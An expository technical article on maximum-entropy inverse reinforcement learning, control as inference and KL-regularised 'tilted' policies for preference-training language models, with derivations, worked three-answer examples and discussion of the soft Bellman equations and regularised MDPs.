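# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, control as inference and preference-tilted policies

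## Policies, rewards and the exponential tilt of a base model

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. To shift those probabilities toward what people prefer, one can give each possible output a numerical score, called its reward, multiply the output's probability by an exponential of that reward, and rescale the results so they add up to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and the resulting distribution is a tilted policy. Actuaries had a version of the method by 1932.

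Two theories that predate large language models lead to the same formula. Control as inference derives behaviour from a reward by treating the choice of actions as probabilistic reasoning. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a way to imitate people by recovering a utility function under which near-optimal behaviour closely resembles the recorded behaviour. On a rival view, neither theory is necessary, and the formula is the solution to an optimisation problem with a penalty term.

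### A language model as a policy

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act from a reward signal. In its standard setting, the Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action at each step, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy gives the probability of every action in every state, and a trajectory is the full record of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each move to a new state. The usual aim, as Levine states it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. This aim gives the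 agent no reason to randomise, because if one action is best, the best policy always takes it.

Text generation is a case of this setting in which some of the parts are trivial. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the correspondence. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, with no chance involved. Generation stops at an end-of-sequence token or at a maximum length. Usually the full text receives a single reward at that point and every earlier step receives zero, as in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds that there is no discounting, so a reward at the end of a long answer counts in full toward its first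 token.

Because the transitions are deterministic, the environment's factors drop out of the product, and the probability of an answer given its prompt is the product of its token probabilities. We can therefore treat the whole answer y as a single action or as a sequence of token choices, and its probability is the same either way. Most of the algebra below uses whole answers. The equivalence is weaker for a model that calls a search engine or holds a conversation, because some of the text in its state then comes from outside and the transitions are random.

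### Entropy, divergence and comparisons

The entropy of a policy π over outputs y measures how widely its probability is spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

It is zero when one output is certain and reaches log n when n outputs are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two policies:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

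The KL divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies give every output the same probability. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an output that π₀ excludes. When a policy is trained toward a target, the reverse KL averages over the trained policy and the forward KL averages over the target. If the policy can't match the target exactly, quite different policies can minimise the two divergences. For text, the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a KL over whole trajectories, the form in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), can also be written as an expected sum of per-token terms.

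If π₀ is uniform over n outputs, then KL(π‖π₀) = log n − H(π), so penalizing divergence from π₀ is equivalent to rewarding entropy. This helps explain why Levine's tutorial, which assumes a uniform prior over actions, is written in terms of maximum entropy, while people who fine-tune language models, starting from a π₀ that is far from uniform, talk about KL.

For some tasks, a program can determine the reward by checking the answer. Otherwise, people supply the evidence for it, either as demonstrations, which are recorded examples of behaviour to imitate or explain, or as pairwise comparisons, in which a rater says which of two outputs is better. Comparing outputs is easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of someone who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two.

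To turn comparisons into rewards, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which also has a long career in rating sports teams:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)]

The log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. The output with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the comparison probabilities, because they depend only on these differences.

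*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the notable motivations for the model and adds a formal one, that under plausible constraints it maximises an explicit measure of simplicity. That is a good reason to start with the model, but a poor reason to believe that it describes people. Zhao treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, since actual labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

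### The tilted policy

Let π₀ be the base model, meaning the model as it stands before preference training. (It has often had some fine-tuning on good examples already.) Fix a prompt; everything below holds prompt by prompt. The standard objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The temperature β is the amount of reward a policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence from the base model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, points out that the objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

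One reason to penalise movement away from the base model is that expected reward alone has a degenerate optimum, which puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the one that maximises the objective. Milder forms, with less fluent and less varied output, had already appeared in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a second reason in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A learned reward is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text.

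The objective has an exact solution. Define

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here π⋆ is the tilted policy and Z, the partition function, is the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. To see that π⋆ maximises J, take logarithms in the definition and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π⋆(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Substitute this into J. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and what remains is

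J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is at least zero, with equality only when π = π⋆. So the tilted policy is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z. The DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives essentially this proof. Fan instead uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

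By the last identity, any policy π falls short of the maximum penalised reward by exactly β KL(π‖π⋆). Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the tilted policy.

The result requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards are bounded above. An output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability at any temperature. Neural networks rarely assign an exact zero, but, as Zhao remarks, the probability of a long sequence can be extremely small, and a tilt of ordinary strength then leaves it negligible. The proof also assumes that π can be any distribution, while a real network can represent only some distributions. Computing Z by adding up its terms is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token answers has 470 digits. Practical algorithms optimise substitutes for J, so the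 formula describes their target but does not guarantee that they reach it.

In terms of odds the formula is simpler, because Z cancels:

π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

The tilted policy's odds between two outputs are the base model's odds multiplied by a factor that, for a given β, depends only on the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to every reward therefore has no effect, just as it had none on comparisons. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

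As β goes to infinity, the penalty for moving away from the base model dominates the reward, the exponential factors all approach one, and π⋆ approaches the base model. The value β log Z then tends to the base model's average reward. As β goes to zero, π⋆ concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward among those the base model can produce, and β log Z tends to that highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their base-model probabilities.

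### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the answer with the highest reward is the least likely.

At β = 1 the exponential factors are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives weights of 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 1.749. Dividing by Z gives the tilted policy, with probabilities 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. At β = 0.5 each factor is squared, and C becomes the most likely answer.

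| Temperature | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Maximum of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ (base model) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

We can check the theorem by comparing the tilted policy with other policies. At β = 1 the tilted policy scores 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, which is log Z, while the unchanged base model scores 0.35. Always answering C earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 3.00 nats, the logarithm of 1/0.05, for a score of −1.00. Even at β = 0.5, which halves the penalty for diverging from the base model, always answering C scores 0.50 against 0.83 for the tilted policy.

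As the temperature β falls, B gains probability at first and later loses it, peaking at about 0.40 near β = 0.76. An answer gains probability only while its reward is above the current average, so B, with a reward of 1, starts to lose probability once C has pulled the average past 1. Entropy also rises before it falls. It is 0.75 nats for the base model, 1.06 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.5, and it drops to zero as β approaches zero. A moderate tilt can therefore make a model's answers more varied if the base model put most of its probability on a mediocre answer.

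The example also works token by token. Let B and C begin with the same token and A with another. The base model picks the shared token with probability 0.30, and the tilt at β = 1 doubles this to 0.389 + 0.211 = 0.60. Every reward arrives at the end, so the doubling depends on what can follow the first token. Calculating the first token's tilted probability requires the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations, which is 3.50 after the shared token and 1 after the other. This average is trivial to compute for three answers, but it is the main computational difficulty with real text.

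### Three readings of the formula

The algebra gives the form of the tilted policy but no reason to want it. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. The posterior is the base model's distribution updated on the assumption that the output is a good one. They value this reading mainly because it distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly.

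One can read the exponential tilt as just the solution to a regularised optimisation problem, without treating anything as a prior or as evidence. On this reading, the penalty is there for its effects, and the exponential form follows from choosing KL as the penalty; a different penalty would produce a different formula. Even people who find the inference framing useful disagree about it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified version of the framing as the principled way to handle learning about an unknown system.

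Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model a person as picking each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward (their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the temperature used here). A comparison is such a choice between two options, and a demonstration is such a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Bradley-Terry is then the tilt of a uniform base model over two outputs at β = 1. An observer who sees enough choices can try to infer the reward from them. They justify the exponential by deriving it as the maximum-entropy distribution for an agent whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best.

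All three readings give the same numbers in the table, but they differ on how to use them. If the reward is a fact about people, it matters whether their choices and comparisons are enough to identify it, and whether learning it separately yields a better policy than fitting the policy directly to the same data, as DPO does. If the tilted policy is a posterior, a training run or sampler that stops short of it makes an inference error, but if it is only the optimum of a convenient objective, stopping short may be harmless or even an improvement. Whether the tilted policy is the right target at all depends on which justification for the exponential one accepts.

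## The view that choosing actions is probabilistic inference

Ordinary control theory uses probability to describe how the world responds to an action, specifies the agent's goal with a separate reward or cost, and finds good behaviour by optimisation. Control as inference puts the reward inside the probability model, where it acts as evidence. To plan, one assumes that the behaviour turned out well and infers which actions probably led to that.

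Levine finds this view attractive because the objective and the algorithm follow once a probabilistic model and a query about it are specified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate method for reinforcement learning, and that finding a policy from rewards and recovering rewards from behaviour become two queries to the same model.

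In an early robotics test, Toussaint (2009, *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*) simulated a humanoid with 39 degrees of freedom that had to touch a target with its right index finger while keeping its balance and not hitting its head. The planner passed messages between neighbouring time steps, much as one would to reconstruct a path from noisy sensor readings. Across two reaching tasks with two cost settings each, one version came close to the best cost in 41% to 54% of the time needed by iLQG, an established trajectory optimiser.

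### Origins, and a class of problems with linear equations

The idea goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who noticed around 1960 that the equations for estimating the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise match the equations for controlling one with quadratic costs. For decades nobody could extend the match much beyond that case. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov traced the difficulty to Kalman's pairing of the curvature of the future cost with the covariance of the estimate. The pairing that generalises uses the inverse covariance instead. The underlying relation is that a probability corresponds to the exponential of a negative cost.

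A second line of work came from decision analysis. Researchers in the 1980s added a binary variable to a decision problem, made its probability proportional to the utility, and conditioned on the variable being true. Toussaint instead used the exponential of the negative cost, so multiplying probabilities across time steps adds the costs. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Attias (2003) with introducing planning as inference as a framework.

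The clearest early case for the exponential came from Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* in 2006. Suppose that a system left alone moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x), which Todorov calls the passive dynamics. The agent may replace these probabilities with any others, u(x′|x), as long as it never makes an impossible move possible. At each step it pays a cost q(x) for being in its state, plus KL(u‖p) for interfering. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onward. Then

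v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u‖p) + Σ u(x′|x) v(x′) }

The minimisation is the penalised problem of the previous section with β = 1, p as the base model and −v(x′) as the reward. Its solution is therefore a tilt, with u(x′|x) proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)), and its minimum is minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. Writing z(x) = exp(−v(x)) turns the whole equation into

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

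This equation is linear in z, so solving one linear system gives the answer without a search over actions. The usual equation for v contains a minimum over actions, so an algorithm has to guess a policy, evaluate it, improve it and repeat. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the tilt with a coin that is fair under its passive dynamics and has a cost of 1 for heads. The optimal agent biases the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27. Ruling out heads altogether would produce a divergence of log 2 = 0.69, which is more than it would save in expected cost.

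Todorov used the linear equation to approximate the length of the shortest path from every router to a destination on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. This was about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding the results down gave every length exactly. Solutions to old tasks can also be combined to solve a new one. If the new task's exponentiated final cost is a weighted sum of those of the old tasks, its z is the same weighted sum of the old ones. A later neuroscience paper, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, builds on the same equation but replaces the passive dynamics with a default policy.

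Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the same class of problems can be solved entirely as inference. The distribution over whole trajectories that minimises the cost is the passive distribution multiplied by the exponentiated negative cost and normalised, so any algorithm for computing marginal probabilities also computes optimal controls. The choice of algorithm still matters a good deal, as their block-stacking experiments showed. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks, six positions and eleven steps. Belief propagation, a standard approximation, failed to converge on larger instances, but a refinement of it called the cluster variation method found a correct plan every time.

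Their other example shows the effect of temperature. Hunters on a grid can each catch a hare alone or pair up for a more valuable stag, and the passive dynamics are a random walk. At a temperature of 10 the hunters settle for hares, because walking toward a shared stag departs too far from the random walk. At 0.1 they cooperate. With ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares, where exact calculation is infeasible, belief propagation produced the same two patterns.

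Linearity requires that the control cost be a KL divergence and that the agent be able to produce the same transitions that noise can. Todorov regards the second condition as more serious because it excludes disturbances that the controls cannot produce, such as someone bumping a robot arm in a direction its motors cannot move it. A language model meets this condition because it sets the probability of every possible next state.

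### From optimality variables to a soft-optimal policy

Levine's tutorial starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, in which actions and transitions are separate. For each time step t it adds a binary optimality variable O_t, with

P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

An action with reward 0 is certain to count as optimal, and one with reward −1 counts as optimal with probability 0.37. Rewards can't be positive, because a probability can't exceed one. With a fixed number of steps, any reward function that has a maximum can meet this condition, because subtracting that maximum from every step lowers the total reward of all trajectories equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. One can also drop O_t and treat exp(r) as an unnormalised weight, as Ziebart did, without changing the calculations. O_t is an unobserved variable introduced to write a preference as evidence, and people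 who dislike the framework tend to object to this step.

Now condition on every step being optimal. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability of an action before any conditioning. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ | O = 1) ∝ p(s₁) × Π π₀(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t))

This is the exponential tilt applied to whole trajectories. An agent, though, has to choose one action at a time, so it needs the posterior for the next action given the present state. Because the process is Markov, the past drops out, and what matters is how likely the rest of the trajectory is to be optimal. Let m(s, a) be the probability that all steps from now on are optimal, given state s and action a, and let m(s) be the same probability before the action is known. These are the backward messages (Levine writes them as β, which here denotes the temperature). They satisfy

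m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Σ p(s′|s, a) m(s′)

m(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) m(s, a)

The computation starts at the last step, where there is no future and m(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)), and works backwards. It visits each combination of state, action and time step once, instead of enumerating trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with length. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) m(s, a) / m(s)

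In logarithms these equations look like ordinary planning. Put Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s). If each action leads to a single next state s′, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of dynamic programming, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. In ordinary planning V would be the largest Q, but here it is the soft value, a log-sum-exp. Levine takes π₀ to be uniform and drops the constant, so V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) and the policy is exp(Q − V). For two actions worth 10 and 0, this soft maximum is 10.00005, almost the same as the ordinary maximum. For actions worth 1 and 0.9, it is 1.64, well above either. If rewards are divided by a temperature β and the resulting values are multiplied by β, the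 soft maximum approaches the ordinary one as β goes to zero.

In the previous section's three-answer example, the average of 3.50 for the shared first token was a backward message, so the token's soft value is log 3.50, or 1.25. This lies between the average reward of the token's continuations under the base model (1.17) and the reward of the best continuation (2), because the tilted policy favours the better continuation but does not always choose it.

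With deterministic transitions and a uniform π₀, minimising the reverse KL from the policy's trajectories to the posterior is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the actions, summed over steps. This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. If π₀ is not uniform, a negative KL divergence from π₀ replaces the entropy term.

### Why the base measure matters

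Treating π₀ as a constant relies on an unstated assumption. For example, suppose an agent can go left (L) and finish with reward 1, or go right (R) and then choose between an ending with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The environment is deterministic, and β = 1.

Under Levine's convention, every path starts with equal weight. The soft value after R is log(e + 1) = 1.31, while L is worth 1. At the start, V = log(e + e + 1) = 1.86, so the probability of L is exp(1 − 1.86) = 0.42. If the base policy is instead uniform at each step, it takes L half the time and each of the other paths a quarter of the time. The soft value after R then falls to log[(e + 1)/2] = 0.62, and the probability of L rises to 0.59.

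| Path | Reward | Base: equal weight per path | Base: uniform at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| R, then the better ending | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| R, then the worse ending | 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Under equal weighting, R is more attractive than L even though no outcome after R is better than L, because the entropy term adds value for having a further choice. If the base policy is instead uniform at each step, the further choice only divides the probability that R already had.

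The equal-weight answer also depends on how the task is described. If the left branch gains a second step with two buttons that do nothing, there are two left paths, and the probability of going left becomes 2e/(3e + 1), or 0.59, even though the task is effectively the same. The effect can be much larger. If R led to a hundred endings, all with reward 0, equal weighting would choose L only 2.6% of the time, while a policy tilted from a base that is uniform at each step would choose it 73% of the time.

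When every state offers the same number of actions and every trajectory has the same length, the two conventions differ only by a constant, which is harmless. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) note this in *What type of inference is planning?*, where they list the conventions as separate kinds of marginal inference. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) keeps the constant and divides the sum in the soft value by the number of actions. In the example above, the number of actions varies, so the constants don't cancel.

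Levine says that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because one can add log π₀(a|s) to the reward. That is correct, but it means that a reward doesn't determine behaviour without a base measure. The two columns of the table apply the same reward to different bases or, equivalently, different rewards to the same base. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this dependence on the base. As β goes to zero, L and the better right-hand ending share all the probability, equally in the first column and two to one in the second.

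Counting routes has some merit. Todorov observes that a state has a lower cost in this framework when the agent can complete its task from there in several ways, and treats this as a built-in preference for tolerating errors. In one example, a state from which every route is equally short requires no control, while a state where the agent has to steer incurs an extra cost of 0.6. A robot that will sometimes slip is better off in the first state. But this argument depends on the passive dynamics describing something real, such as how the system drifts when left alone.

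If all text strings were weighted equally, long gibberish would outweigh everything else unless its reward were very low, because the number of possible strings multiplies by the vocabulary size with every added token. A language model used as π₀ avoids this by giving nearly all strings negligible weight.

### How conditioning on success goes wrong under chance

So far each action has led to one next state. When transitions are random, the logarithm of the first message equation is

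Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′|s, a) exp V(s′)

This Bellman equation averages exp V over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, whereas an ordinary one averages V itself. As a result, a single very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

A gamble that gives a reward of +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise has a mean of −4, but its value under exact conditioning is log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁻⁵) = +2.70. If the alternative is a certain reward of 0 and the base policy chooses each option with equal probability, conditioning on optimality selects the gamble with probability 0.94.

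The inference is correct. Given that things went well and that the agent gambled, the posterior probability that it won is 0.9996. But success is evidence about luck as well as about the agent's choice, and the agent controls only its choice. Levine explains that exact inference treats the agent as if it could influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. An agent with that influence would prevent the unlikely disasters.

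How much this matters depends on the stakes relative to the temperature. At β = 10 the gamble's value is −3.41, not far from its mean, and as β approaches zero its value approaches +5, its best possible outcome. With small stakes, one might never notice the flaw. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) works out a milder case in which two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and otherwise 0. Exact conditioning chooses the better action 63.9% of the time, and exponentiating the expected rewards gives 64.6%.

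Toussaint had already pointed out that maximising the likelihood of success is not in general the same as minimising expected cost, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Toussaint accepted both as interesting definitions of optimality. That is reasonable for a robot following a planned path with little noise, but not for an agent that has to decide whether to gamble.

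### The variational repair

Levine's repair is to forbid the inference from revising its beliefs about chance. Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family, usually in reverse KL. Here the family consists of trajectory distributions of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) Π π(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities, and only the policy π is free. When one writes out the divergence between q and the posterior, the transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. What remains is a lower bound on the log-probability of success:

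log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ KL(π(·|s_t)‖π₀(·|s_t))]

The right-hand side is the penalised objective J of the previous section at β = 1, summed over time steps. To maximise it, start at the last step. There the problem is a single choice with a KL penalty, whose solution is a tilt and whose maximum is V(s). One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem with the expected V of the next state added to the reward. Repeating this gives

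Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) exp Q(s, a)

and again π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the soft Bellman equations. They take an ordinary average over what chance decides and a soft maximum over what the agent decides. The gamble is now worth −4, and the agent takes it over a sure 0 with probability 0.018.

Whether an approximation repairs the flaw depends on the family chosen. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* shows that a different approximation, which treats the unknown transition probabilities and the path as independent but leaves the dynamics free, still tilts the dynamics towards high-value successors. The approximation that does repair the flaw is far from the exact posterior. For the gamble alone, the log-probability of success is 2.70 and the bound is −4. The gap of 6.70 nats is the divergence between the true odds and the odds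 given success. Statisticians normally restrict the family because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, and they accept the gap as a drawback. Here the exact posterior is easy to compute but leads to bad decisions, so the family is restricted to avoid it.

That counts against the strongest version of the view, which holds that the objective follows from writing down a model. Levine concedes that fixing the dynamics by hand is somewhat unsatisfying, then shows that it has a variational interpretation. But the model doesn't determine which factors to fix. The transitions are fixed because agents can't control the outcomes of random transitions, and one has to know this fact about decisions beforehand.

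Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues make the related complaint that papers on planning as inference differ in which kind of inference they mean. Some compute marginal probabilities, others the single most probable trajectory, and others the best fixed sequence of actions averaged over random outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all of these as one variational problem with different entropy terms, and show that planning needs a different set of terms, which includes the entropy of the transitions but not that of the actions. The older kinds are adequate only when the environment is nearly deterministic. Their version has a risk parameter, and as it goes to zero, the objective becomes the usual one of maximizing expected reward. A defender can therefore still say that planning is inference, but it is a kind of inference constructed specifically for planning.

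Tolpin puts a distribution on deterministic policies instead of conditioning trajectories on fictitious observations, and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return. Luck is then averaged out before the exponential is taken, so the gamble is not overvalued. For a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as the soft Bellman equations, but the two methods differ when an agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the episode with reward 1, and the other pays nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability ρ. The distribution over policies gives the second action a probability of 0.27 for any ρ. Solving the entropy-regularised equation at ρ = 0.9 gives 0.78, because returning keeps the reward available and adds more entropy on each visit. With a uniform base policy in place of the bare entropy, the figure is 0.46. The variational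 repair therefore removes the optimism about chance but leaves an objective that differs from expected reward.

All of these calculations assume known transition probabilities. There is a separate dispute about whether the framework can handle an environment that the agent still has to learn about.

### Why text generation escapes the problem

Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so the sum over next states has one term. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, and the exact and repaired equations for Q are identical. With no random transitions, conditioning cannot make lucky outcomes more probable. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of fine-tuning can therefore use exact conditioning without producing a reckless policy.

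The soft value of a partial text is still a log-average of exponentials over possible continuations, which resembles the formula that overvalued the gamble. Here the optimism is warranted, because a tilted model can influence which continuation occurs, while a gambler can't influence a die. If one continuation in ten is excellent and the rest are poor, the model can steer toward the excellent one when it reaches that point.

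The exemption does not cover a model that calls a search engine or holds a conversation, because exact conditioning would again favour actions that earn a high reward only if the reply happens to be favourable. In Tolpin's two-action example the reward itself is random, as it is when an inconsistent grader scores a model's answers. Exponentiating each score before averaging causes the same problem, and averaging the scores first avoids it.

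### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Large problems have too many states to tabulate messages for each one, so practical algorithms train neural networks to approximate the messages. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) toward the observed reward plus the largest Q in the next state. Soft Q-learning, as Levine presents it, replaces that maximum with a log-sum-exp. It needs no separate policy network, because exp(Q − V) already defines the policy. When there are only a few possible actions, sampling from this policy only requires normalising. With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, both computing the soft value V and sampling require further approximation.

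Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an explicit policy (the actor) alongside networks that estimate its soft values (the critic). The critic learns from the soft Bellman equations, and the actor moves toward the tilted policy that the critic implies. Levine argues for this arrangement because neither the messages nor the policy will be exact, and it represents both sources of error. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this variational approach from the simpler practice of imitating one's own successful attempts, which makes a single update by Bayes' rule. The variational approach defines a new, regularised control problem that an algorithm has to solve by repeated improvement.

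Levine reports that these methods improve stability and exploration, and gives an example in which randomness is useful in itself. Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for speed in any direction. A standard method would train the robot to run in one arbitrary direction. With the maximum-entropy policy, the robot runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes the policy a better starting point for later training on a particular route.

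The framework is still used for language models. *Follow the Winners* (2026), on fine-tuning without a critic, places its method in this lineage but notes that the posterior matches the optimal or soft-optimal policy only under specific modelling assumptions. Dropping the critic is easier for text than for robots because a program can score the answer once it is finished. But the backward message at each token still indicates how promising the possible continuations of a partial answer are, and methods that steer generation without retraining, such as sequential Monte Carlo, have to estimate it in some other way.

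## The view that entropy and KL terms are only regularisers

The soft Bellman equations also follow from maximising a penalised reward, without inference. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives value iteration and policy iteration this way, relative to an arbitrary baseline policy. On this view, the inference formulation adds only the assumption that the likelihood of optimality, an event nobody observes, is exponential in reward. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, call this likelihood peculiar and arbitrary, and attribute its wide acceptance to mathematical convenience.

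The three-answer example, with base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If the probability of counting as optimal were instead proportional to r + 1, with values of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for A, B and C, Bayes' rule would give probabilities of 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11. The exponential at β = 1 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

The exponential form can be defended by requiring that only the total reward of a trajectory matter. The likelihood f must then satisfy f(r₁ + r₂) = f(r₁) f(r₂), and the only continuous, increasing solutions are exponentials. This argument does not determine the scale β. Someone who picks β by looking at the outputs is setting the weight of a penalty, and it seems more honest to describe the choice that way.

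### Regularised decision processes

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the optimisation view in general. They replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with

V(s) = max over π of { Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − Ω(π) }

where Ω can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities. Strong convexity guarantees a single best policy in each state, and with discounting, repeated application of the equation still converges to a unique solution. Negative entropy and KL divergence, each multiplied by β, give back the soft-optimal policies of the previous section. Another choice, the negative Tsallis entropy ½(Σ π(a)² − 1), leads to a policy called sparsemax, which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

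A policy optimised with a regulariser can earn less unpenalised reward than one optimised without it. Geist and colleagues bound this loss by the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For entropy at β = 0.1 with ten actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 23, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm can avoid the loss by penalising distance from its own previous policy instead of from a fixed one, a method related to mirror descent in convex optimisation. Geist and colleagues also analyse how errors accumulate, but they get the same error bound with and without regularisation, so, as they acknowledge, the analysis does not explain why regularised algorithms do so well in practice.

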